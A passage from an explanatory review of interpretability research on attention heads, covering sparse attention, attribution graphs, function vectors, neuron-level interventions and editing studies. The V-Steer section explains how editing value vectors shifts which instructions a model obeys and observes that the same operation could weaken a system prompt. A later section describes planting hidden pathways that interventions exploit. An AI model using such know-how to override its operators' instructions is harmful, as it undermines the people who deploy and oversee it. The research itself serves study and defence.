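Both models learned to add. In the ordinary model, information about every digit is spread across all the positions, and the attention patterns show no recognisable method. In the sparse model's first layer, the position for each digit of the answer attends to the two digits in the same column. For 47 + 38, the tens position would attend to the 4 and the 3. In the second layer, it attends to the carried 1 only if there is one, so for 41 + 32 that link is inactive. A person can check this against the method taught at school.

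The comparison shows that addition doesn't require diffuse attention, but the ordinary model may not have been adding column by column. The same doubt applies to the language models.

### What 0.22 per cent means for one head

Draye and colleagues measured the active share on texts of the length used in training, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A head's attention pattern is a square table, and half of it is always empty because tokens can't read from later ones. They don't state whether the active share is a percentage of the full table or only of the links a head can use.

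| | GPT-2, 64 tokens | OLMo-7B, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of positions | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Usable links | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Active links per head, as a share of all pairs | 9 | 1,153 |
| Active links per head, as a share of usable links | 4.6 | 578 |

Either way, an average GPT-2 head has fewer than ten open links over the whole text, so at most positions it reads nothing. An OLMo head has between 1.1 and 2.3 open links per position on average. OLMo has over a hundred times as many links left per head, although the percentages look similar. It also has more heads, 1,024 compared with GPT-2's 144. In total, GPT-2 has roughly 660 to 1,300 open links, few enough for a patient person to go through. OLMo has 590,000 to 1.2 million, so the larger model still needs a search, though a smaller one than without sparse attention.

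A preliminary test suggests that the method still works on longer texts. Draye and colleagues retrained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens and kept about 0.4 per cent of its links. On two tasks that involve finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, the sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for an ordinary version trained on the same data.

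### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues also tested whether fewer links mean smaller circuits. They used activation patching on the original and sparse models to score each head by its effect on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They kept only the highest-scoring heads, froze the rest at zero or at an average value, and counted how many heads they needed to preserve 90 per cent of that difference. They did the same for individual links. This is close to the strict test of sufficiency, since the parts outside the circuit can't respond to the prompt.

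On a copying prompt, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Their attention patterns are also easy to recognise because each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance, as in an induction head.

The other GPT-2 tasks are standard in circuit research. Indirect object identification uses prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the answer is "John". In the greater-than task, the model gives the end of a period that began in a given year. OLMo was tested on a longer version of indirect object identification and on supplying an argument's name in the documentation of a Python function. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

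The circuit has fewer links partly because retraining cut GPT-2's active links by a factor of about 450, and the circuit's links fell by a smaller factor than that. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, although some heads in the sparse model are almost entirely inactive. The smallest reduction, 1.4 times fewer heads, is only a slight simplification.

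### Attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and links shows where information travels but not what it is, which attribution graphs do show. An attribution graph describes a model's run on one prompt. Its nodes are the sparse features active in that run, the input words and the predicted next word, and each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to the other.

To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with a transcoder, which computes roughly the same output as a sum of sparse features. Draye and colleagues use the cross-layer kind, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of several layers. The researchers then treat the attention patterns from that run as fixed numbers. With everything nonlinear held constant, one feature's effect on a later one is a simple product:

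attribution = f · J g

Here f is the direction the earlier feature writes, g is the direction the later feature reads, and J is a matrix that sums over all paths between them, whichever heads they pass through.

Fixing the attention patterns makes attribution easier to calculate, but the graph may show that a feature for "large" contributes to the answer "small" without showing which heads carried it or why they attended to "large". To measure one head's share, Draye and colleagues recompute the attribution with all paths through that head blocked, then subtract the result from the original total. If the total drops from 1.0 to 0.7, the head's share is 0.3. In an ordinary model, repeating this for many heads and links takes hours per graph. In the sparse model, the calculation takes minutes because it can skip closed links, whose share is exactly zero.

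On ten graphs from GPT-2, accounting for 90 per cent of a connection took 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (single attention links) and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. The comparison excludes OLMo because training cross-layer transcoders for a model of that size would have taken too much compute.

### "The opposite of 'large' is"

One graph covers an antonym prompt with no worked examples: *The opposite of "large" is*, followed by an opening quotation mark. The sparse GPT-2 completes it with "small". The graph has 459 features, but Draye and colleagues remove those that contribute little, leaving 82. Most of the 82 belong to four groups: features for opposition, mainly at "opposite"; features for size, mainly at "large"; features that respond to text in quotation marks; and the prediction "small", with a few features that precede it.

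The size features connect directly to "small". In the sparse model, five links in late layers carry 80 per cent of that connection. All five run from the final quotation mark back to "large" and act in parallel. In the original GPT-2, the same share takes more than forty heads.

Draye and colleagues then look at why these links are open. The query at the final position depends mainly on the quotation-mark features, and the key at "large" depends on the features for size and opposition. On their account, the word "opposite" marks "large" as the word to act on. The final position attends to the marked word, and the value and output matrices of the five heads turn its representation into that of "small".

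If this is right, the information about the task sits partly at the position of the input word, unlike in the few-shot case, where function vector heads collect it at the last token from the examples' answers. However, the evidence for this route is a set of attribution scores, which describe a linear approximation of one run. A stronger test would be to remove the opposition features from the keys and check whether the model stops outputting "small".

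### Whether the circuit belongs to the original model

An auditor who wants to know how the ordinary GPT-2 produces "small" might trace the sparse version instead. That trace explains the ordinary model only if retraining left the mechanism in place. Similar predictions don't guarantee this, since the two addition models gave the same sums by visibly different means.

Draye and colleagues found that the highest-scoring heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent on the names and greater-than tasks. They don't say how much overlap chance would produce, which depends heavily on how many heads they compared. Two random sets of 60 heads out of 144 would share about 42 per cent, while two random sets of 10 would share about 7 per cent. They do give a baseline for individual links. A sparse head's open links matched the strongest links of the same head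 in the original 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads.

So most of the links are new. Draye and colleagues accept this and say their goal was for the model to reorganise its computation into something simpler, not to preserve the original circuit. That is a reasonable aim for someone who intends to use the sparse model, since the circuit then belongs to the model in use. For someone studying the original model, the sparse circuit is a hypothesis that they can test by patching the original model's heads.

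Even a successful test might not identify the only mechanism for a task. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports that unmodified language models contain several sparse sub-circuits, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads. Retraining a model to make its attention sparse may favour one of several sub-circuits that the original could have used.

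Weights can also be made sparse. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train small transformers from scratch with nearly all their weights at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues class both approaches as interpretability by design. Weight sparsity also covers the MLPs, which Draye and colleagues leave dense, and there is no original model for the trained one to diverge from. However, this method explains a new model rather than one people already use.

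### Links are not influential words

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, had doubted that sparsity would help at all. They point out that attention weights apply to internal representations. By the time a head reads from the position of "large", the vector there may contain much more than information about that word, so the common assumption that sparse attention picks out the few words that influenced the output may be wrong.

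A study described in the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) tested recurrent and transformer models on three text classification tasks, using a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Each internal representation depended only weakly on the word at its own position, with or without sparsity. Sparse attention also agreed less well than ordinary attention with other measures of which words mattered.

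The newer patching results don't overturn this. Draye and colleagues show that a few links are enough to preserve a model's preference for the right answer, but not that the words at the far ends of those links are the ones that influenced that preference. In their own example, the key at "large" depends partly on the word "opposite", two positions earlier, not counting punctuation.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit its surroundings. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Someone who looked only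 at the link would wrongly conclude that the word "a" itself mattered. Sparse links help researchers trace information back one step at a time, but Meister and colleagues' warning applies if they stop after the first step.

### Tracing attention scores with singular vectors

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and simplify the explanation. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) ask which earlier components made an attention head attend where it did.

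A head's query and key matrices enter its attention score only as a product, Ω. If xᵢ is the hidden state at the reading position and xⱼ the one at an earlier position, the score is xᵢ · Ω xⱼ, leaving aside the constant divisor. A singular value decomposition, which is available for any matrix, splits this into a sum:

score = s₁(xᵢ · u₁)(v₁ · xⱼ) + s₂(xᵢ · u₂)(v₂ · xⱼ) + …

The sizes s and the directions u and v depend only on the head. Each term, or channel, is large only if one position has a component along u and the other has a component along the matching v. Usually a few channels account for nearly all of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, a 2024 forerunner of the method, used this sparsity to trace the names task in GPT-2.

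The hidden state is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score can be further divided among those components. As an invented example, take a head with two channels, of sizes 3 and 0.5. The reading position has 2 along u₁ and 1 along u₂, and the position of "large" has 1 along v₁ and 2 along v₂. The score is 3 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 7. If the only other position scores 3, "large" gets a weight of 0.98. Suppose one earlier head wrote 1.8 of the 2 along u₁. Without that contribution, the score is 1.6 and the weight falls to 0.20, so the strong link to "large" depended on what that head wrote in the first channel.

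The first version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear measure, a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the actual attention weight. They start with every combination of a component and a channel, remove the most influential one, recompute the weight, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold. They then repeat the process for each head they find, working back towards the input. This method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

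| Task and model | Connections, first version | Connections, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Names, GPT-2 | 639 | 154 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 | 594 | 81 |

The model and its weights are the same in both columns, but on Gemma a better tracing method made the circuit 33 times smaller. A circuit's size therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and some of the apparent complexity of ordinary attention may come from crude tracing methods. These counts can't be compared directly with Draye's, because a connection here means one component writing in particular channels that a later head reads, rather than one attention link.

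Franco and colleagues require that removing the traced contributions would stop the head from attending where it did. This supports a claim about attention and a weaker claim about the model's answer, although removing such contributions often did affect performance on the names task. A small circuit may also still be hard to interpret. They had a language model write a short description of each contribution, then checked whether the description fitted texts where the contribution was strong better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63 per cent of contributions in GPT-2 and 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The test is a low bar, meant only to separate signal from noise.

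### Explaining a link through pairs of features

A singular vector is a direction that suits the matrix, and it needn't correspond to a concept. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse features instead. They write each hidden state as a sum of features, plus a bias and whatever error remains. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for every pair of features:

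term for features a and b = (activation of a at i) × (activation of b at j) × (direction of a · Ω direction of b)

The largest terms explain why the head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in an attribution graph. They multiply the activations of the two connected features, the head's attention weight, and the degree to which the head's value and output matrices turn one feature into the other. Information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers avoid tracing all these chains by computing connections only between neighbouring layers.

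In Kamath and colleagues' antonym example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "` with "grand". A limited set of heads carries the connection from "small" to "large". Opposition features on the query side and adjective features on the key side stand out in these heads' attention scores. When the researchers suppressed the opposition features, the model largely stopped predicting "grand" and moved towards "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

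This is the intervention that the "large" example lacks, done on an ordinary model. Draye and colleagues consider their result consistent with it, but the opposition features act through the query in Haiku and through the key in the sparse GPT-2. The difference could come from the model, the language or the retraining, and it is a good reason not to assume that the sparse circuit shows how models handle antonyms in general.

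The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Some of Haiku's attention heads attend from a colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku appears to use these heads rather than work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow". When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

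Such interventions often have to cover many heads. To stop Haiku from repeating the name "Aunt Sally" in one prompt, the researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating.

The explanation covers each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete. A head may attend to "large" because every other position scored lower, and the method cannot automatically find what kept those scores low. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, but error terms hid much of how that feature arose.

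### Replacing heads with simpler units

All these methods treat the attention head as the basic unit, but it may not be a natural one. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that one head does several jobs and that one job can be spread over several heads. They train a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. The replacement has thousands of small heads, each of which can write in only one direction, and it uses only the most active ones at each token. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the original 32, with 128 active at a time.

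Some of the small heads have very specific roles. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, the small heads were about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

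| Approach | What it changes or adds | How it explains a link |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse post-training (Draye and colleagues) | Retrains the model | Most alternatives are exactly zero |
| Singular vectors (Franco and colleagues) | Nothing | Earlier components writing in a few channels |
| Feature pairs (Kamath and colleagues) | Sparse autoencoders at each layer | Pairs of features in the query and key |
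| Low-rank decomposition (He and colleagues) | A trained replacement for attention | A small head with a single output direction |

He and colleagues leave the original model unchanged, but they explain the replacement, whose units may partly reflect its design. They report that about a quarter of the small heads correspond to work spread over several original heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case of such spreading in a real language model. Both statements can be true if the spreading comes from how the replacement divides up the work, and nobody has ruled that out.

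Luger and colleagues also object that a single output direction is too narrow for some behaviours. An induction head can copy any word, but a replacement with one direction per head needs many heads to do the same. He and colleagues do find separate small heads for copying "you", "ve" and last names.

There is better evidence that one head can do several jobs. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the first. Earlier work had studied only its role with line breaks. It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. The researchers found this odd limit by trying one year after another, since neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed it.

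## Changing behaviour through the located components

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without a full account of its circuits. Changing one hidden state may be enough. Hendel and colleagues, for example, injected vectors that overrode the examples in the prompt. The practical questions are where to intervene, how strongly, and what else the intervention changes.

### Triggering a task in ordinary text

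Function vectors come from prompts that list questions and answers in a fixed format. Todd and colleagues tested whether the vectors also work in ordinary sentences, such as one that begins *The word "x", means*. They added the vector, unscaled, after layer 9 of GPT-J's 28, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within five tokens, or ten for capital cities.

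| Start of the text | Task of the vector | GPT-J alone | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | Antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | Antonym | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | Antonym | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| The word "x", means | English to French | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | English to French | 0.0% | 19.0% |
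| The word "x", means | Plural | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | Capital city | 23.2% | 70.4% |

The antonym scores are close to those for bare zero-shot prompts, so this vector does not depend on the question-and-answer format. The French rows show that the wording can still matter a lot.

The scores don't measure whether the resulting text makes sense. With the antonym vector, GPT-J wrote that "limitless" means "finite" and that "erroneous" is a synonym for "correct", and both count as successes. The capital vector disrupted the text less. After a sentence about visiting Mongolia, the model mentioned Ulaanbaatar, which fits the text.

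The French vector also affected more than the word it was meant to translate. When asked for a synonym of "link", GPT-J gave "lien" and then continued the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues think this suggests that the vector captures more than the single-word task it came from. Adding the vector at every generated token probably makes this side effect worse.

The effect of a function vector also depends on the layer where it is added. In zero-shot tests on Llama 2 70B, the effect dropped sharply after about layer 48 of 80.

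### Adding and subtracting tasks

A user may want a task for which there is no vector yet. Todd and colleagues tried to build one by arithmetic, using lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", First-Capital returns "Rome" and Last-Copy returns "France". The missing task, Last-Capital, should return "Paris". Its vector is

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

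Adding the Last-Copy and First-Capital vectors and subtracting First-Copy works if each vector is roughly the sum of one part for which item to select and another for what to do with it. The sum then contains "last", "copy", "first" and "capital", and subtracting First-Copy leaves "last" and "capital".

The table compares the composed vector with ten worked examples and with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task. Its scores, unlike the earlier ones, include queries that GPT-J gets wrong even with examples.

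| Task on the last item (GPT-J) | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the composed vector scored nearly twice as high as the examples in GPT-J. The model may be able to recall capitals but have difficulty inferring from the examples that it should use the last country, and the vector arithmetic would remove the need for that inference. The composed vector did not outperform the examples in every model. In Llama 2 13B, it scored only 0.37 on the same task, compared with 0.73 for the extracted vector and 0.86 for the examples. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the examples.

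Composition failed for the French task in all three models, but the vector arithmetic is not the only cause. Llama 2 70B scored 0.84 with examples in the prompt, 0.13 with the extracted vector and 0.17 with the composed vector, so a function vector carries this combined task badly whether it is extracted or composed.

This arithmetic combines tasks, whereas the older observation was that adding a fixed vector to one word's representation can give a related word. A fixed offset v could not produce antonyms in both directions, because if "big" + v = "small" and "small" + v = "big", then 2v = 0 and the two words would have the same vector. A function vector can still trigger the antonym task because later layers convert the word to its antonym. For the same reason, a "next item" vector can make GPT-J answer "z" with "a".

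### Changing as few neurons as possible

A function vector changes thousands of numbers at once, most of which may be irrelevant. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) look for a handful of numbers that are enough to change the model's behaviour. They search among the individual entries of each attention head's output at the last token, before the output matrix is applied. Qwen 3 8B has 147,456 of these entries. They call the entries neurons, although the term more often refers to units in an MLP.

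The method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), works as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples and 100 with none. For each neuron, subtract its average without examples from its average with them. Call the difference d.
2. On the zero-shot prompts, compute the gradient of the right answer's logit for each neuron, using relevance-propagation rules like those of Pham and colleagues to reduce noise.
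3. Multiply this gradient by d to estimate what the change would do, and keep the n neurons with the highest estimates.
4. Give each neuron a strength s, starting at 1. Adjust the strengths to raise the probability of the right answer, swapping neurons in and out but never using more than n.
5. To use the result, add s × d to each chosen neuron during a zero-shot run.

Step 4 is necessary because the estimates in step 3 don't account for interactions between neurons. It takes up to 50 rounds, and the researchers repeat it from ten starting points.

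Ernst and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x and multiplies the two copies, so its output is x². For an input of 3 the output is 9. Adding 1 to the input before it is copied gives 4 × 4 = 16, a gain of 7. Adding 2 to just one of the copies gives 5 × 3 = 15, a gain of 6. Making both changes gives 6 × 4 = 24, a gain of 15, while the separate gains add up to only 13.

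Gradients taken at the start predict a gain of 6 from each change, or 12 in total. If we make the second change and then recompute the gradient for the first, its predicted gain rises to 8 and the total to 14. Recomputing the gradient after each change therefore captures the interaction. Transformers contain many such products, since attention multiplies weights by values, and their nonlinear functions create further interactions between layers.

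Among the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, some made the right answer less likely. When the researchers changed neurons in pairs, the best strength differed between the two.

They tested DSI on 12 of Todd's tasks, six where the answer has to come from the model's knowledge and six where it already appears in the prompt. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy. The "first estimate" column shows results without step 4, using one shared strength for all 64 neurons.

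| Model and tasks | No change | Function vector, best layer | 64 neurons, first estimate | 64 neurons, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B, answer not in prompt | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B, answer not in prompt | 0.01 | – | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 8B, answer in prompt | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
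| Gemma 3 4B, answer in prompt | 0.12 | – | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Sixty-four neurons, less than 0.1 per cent of the total in each model, often did as well as ten worked examples, and many tasks needed only 4 to 32. Using thousands of neurons instead of 64 raised the averages by no more than 0.03. Gemma 3 has no function vector scores because it normalises attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so the usual vectors don't fit.

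The comparison favours DSI in one respect, because DSI uses the right answers to tune a separate set of neurons for each task, while a function vector adds up average outputs from one set of heads for all tasks. A trained vector like that of Yang, Cho and colleagues would be a closer match, but the 12-task comparison leaves it out. So the result shows how small an effective change can be, but not that changing neurons works better than using vectors in general.

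DSI also works on longer text, though it needs more neurons. Ernst and colleagues used it to make two Gemma 2 models bring given concepts into their answers, testing 500 concepts per model. A language model scored each answer for its use of the concept, its adherence to the original instruction and its fluency, and a zero on any of these made the whole score zero. With 64 neurons, DSI matched older methods that change the full hidden state, but it needed about a thousand to match recent ones.

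Many of the neurons were not specific to one concept. More than 80 per cent of the 256-neuron sets that worked well in the larger model shared the same 81 neurons. These may help to express any concept, so an auditor who found them in the set for informal speech, for example, should not label them "informal speech neurons".

### Training offsets at selected heads

When a model does a task badly even with examples, its own activations may not contain a good enough vector to extract. An alternative is to train a small addition at selected heads. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, did this two years before DSI, in two steps:

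1. Multiply each entry of every head's output by a trainable factor, with a penalty that keeps most factors near 1. Train the factors on the task and select the heads whose factors moved furthest.
2. Discard the factors. For each selected head, train an offset, a fixed vector that the model adds to the head's output at every token.

Yin and colleagues left the original weights unchanged. They selected 3 per cent of attention heads, or 32 in Llama 2 7B, and used at most 500 training examples per task. The model's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 58.1 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It rose from 18.9 to 73.4 per cent on questions that require reasoning from an invented fact, and from 64.7 to 89.7 per cent on questions about family relationships.

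When it uses 10 per cent of the attention heads, the method trains about 12,000 parameters in this model. LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by adding small matrices to its weights, trains 4.2 million. The two performed about equally well on these tasks, with LoRA slightly ahead on common sense and mathematics.

Yin and colleagues' method had small side effects in the one case they examined. After training with it on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2 7B averaged 60.5 per cent on three unrelated sets of questions, compared with 60.0 before. LoRA lowered the average to 58.8. Inference-time intervention, an older method that adds extracted vectors to selected heads, lowered it to 56.9.

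### Making a model respect the priority of instructions

Companies that deploy a model usually give it a system prompt, which is supposed to override any conflicting instruction in the user's message. Models often get this wrong. If the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, the model may well answer in French. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, try to correct this by intervening on the attention heads that give the user's instruction too much influence.

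The V-Steer method first has the model read the prompt and finds the word the model is about to produce, such as "Je". A head's direct contribution to that word's logit is a sum over the positions the head reads from. Each term is the attention weight multiplied by how far the value vector at that position, once multiplied by the output matrix, points towards the word. V-Steer adds up the terms separately for the system instruction and the user's instruction, and selects every head where the user's total is clearly larger.

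In those heads it multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. If a head gave the two instructions weights of 0.1 and 0.4 (invented numbers), the edit would make them act like 0.35 and 0.1. The model stores value vectors in memory after reading the prompt and reuses them for each new word, so a single edit lasts for the whole answer. Editing the attention weights would have a similar effect, but it made generation 2.4 times slower.

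On simple conflicts of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt 6.8 per cent of the time without V-Steer and 83.5 per cent with it. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent on one set of prompts. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to always follow the constraint did not raise any model's rate above 32 per cent.

V-Steer's results are less impressive on a broader and more realistic benchmark, where it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11.4 to 38.3 per cent overall and from 15.2 to 39.1 per cent on the safety questions. Versions of the model trained to respect system prompts scored between 60.6 and 85.5 per cent on the safety questions. V-Steer takes much less compute than training, but these results suggest it is not a substitute where safety depends on the system prompt.

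It has other costs as well:

- V-Steer needs to know which words conflict. A simpler version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. Less suppression (a factor of 0.75) kept it at 64.2, but the model then followed the system prompt only 60.6 per cent of the time in the simple conflicts.
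- When the two instructions agreed, the average score fell by just 2 points, but the two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5.
- Editing every head, rather than the selected ones, gave slightly better obedience. It also made the model fall into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29 per cent of answers.

The operation does not distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones. In another experiment, both instructions came from the user, with one attributed to a more senior person. When Zeng and colleagues boosted the junior person's instruction, Llama 3.1 8B followed the senior person's instruction 14.9 per cent of the time, down from 42.1 per cent. Anyone with access to the stored values could use the same operation to weaken a system prompt.

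### Relations between objects in an image

The experiments described so far used only text. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, apply the same operations to questions about images, using OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each question shows a picture and names one object in it, and the model has to name a second object that has a certain relation to the first, such as being above it. The prompt never states the relation, so the model has to infer it from four earlier pictures with answers.

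The researchers ranked heads with Todd's patching procedure. The four examples in each corrupted prompt showed different relations, so the prompt did not indicate any single one. They kept the top ten heads for each relation and added the resulting vector at a middle layer (layer 19 for artificial images and layer 8 for photographs). They then trained the vectors on further questions while keeping the model's weights fixed.

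| Artificial images | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, four examples | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| New objects, extracted vector | 11.0% | 23.3% |
| New objects, trained vector | 13.6% | 72.2% |
| New relations, four examples | 8.1% | 28.7% |
| New relations, combined vector | 16.8% | 45.1% |

The artificial pictures contain five objects besides the named one, so guessing among them would be right 20 per cent of the time. By that standard, Qwen3-VL learned very little from the examples, and the extracted vector added little more. The jump to 72.2 per cent shows that the model can use information about relations when given a suitable vector, but it is only weak evidence that the original vector contained much of that information.

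The last row concerns diagonal relations, such as "above and to the right", which had no vectors of their own. Fu and colleagues took one example with a known answer and measured how probable each of the four basic vectors made that answer. They then added the vectors, using these probabilities, scaled to sum to one, as weights. If "above" gave the answer a probability of 0.4, "right of" 0.3, "left of" 0.08 and "below" 0.02 (invented numbers), the weights would be 0.5, 0.375, 0.1 and 0.025. This arithmetic is less demanding than Todd's, because the example determines the weights, but it worked in both models.

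The evidence that function vectors extend to images is limited. Fu and colleagues searched only the language part of each model, which receives the image after a separate network has processed it, and they tested few kinds of relation.

### Why a successful edit does not reveal the model's own route

Making a model truthful by editing certain heads does not show that truthfulness is located in those heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference from editing to location on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and it failed badly.

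They first repeated an earlier experiment. Probes picked out the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, and adding a mean difference at those heads made the model more truthful. The same edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would consider this good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean difference with the best edit they could find by training it to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as training all the heads' output matrices, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as the full training, and the probes had not rated any of those five heads highly. The chosen heads had looked special mainly because the mean-difference edit was weak everywhere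 else.

The architecture makes this result less surprising. Every head adds its output to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the total. If some vector in the stream makes later layers produce true answers, any head that can write something close to it will do, whether or not it ever does so in normal use. (The single-head edits were not perfectly confined, since their strength could depend on the output of every head in the layer.)

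Yin and colleagues' results support localisation more than Wang and Veitch's do. Across three models and three tasks, offsets at their selected heads averaged 73.4 per cent, compared with 69.4 at random heads. Training offsets at random heads therefore gave nearly all the benefit, but the choice of heads still helped. It helped most on TruthfulQA, where Llama 2 7B scored 58.1 per cent with the selected heads and 46.6 with random ones. The two studies measured truthfulness differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues used multiple-choice scores for this comparison, while Wang and Veitch mainly judged the model's written answers. On multiple-choice scores, Wang and Veitch also found a slight advantage for the heads chosen by probes.

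With the newer methods too, a located component is useful to know about but may be one of many good places to intervene. Ernst and colleagues found that DSI with 64 or more neurons worked about as well when restricted to a single layer as when it could use all layers. Steering all heads with V-Steer produced as much obedience as steering only the selected ones, so selection mostly reduced the damage. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the heads they identified form a stable circuit for priority.

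*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already pointed out that a successful edit does not show whether success rises with the strength of the localisation evidence, whether the edited component is necessary, or whether editing another would have worked better. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering vector as a control handle. Before calling it a variable that the model itself uses, they would want evidence that it works on other kinds of input, affects little besides the intended concept, and combines properly with the model's other computations. Todd's antonym vector does well on the first test, the French vector does poorly on the second, and the arithmetic gives mixed results on the third.

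Grant and colleagues warn that an edit can also work through a pathway that normal inputs never activate. To find out how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added units with thresholds just above any value the test prompts produced, so the units stayed at zero and the models behaved as before. An intervention that pushed the hidden state further could switch the units on. Liu and Chen then turned them off again to check which successful interventions had depended on them.

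Trained interventions readily found the pathways. Distributed alignment search was tested on a task of choosing "he" or "she". At least for the kinds of pathway that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, the planted units produced most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. Someone who checked only for the right pronoun would have wrongly attributed these successes to the model's own mechanism.

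These pathways were planted deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary models. Liu and Chen tested that separately by keeping later neurons within the range they show on normal prompts and checking whether the intervention still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent in one test of choosing "is" or "are", where the researchers had excluded the directions that carry the real information from the search. The low figures suggest that gross distortions are uncommon, but the check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

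## Checking that a located component does what is claimed

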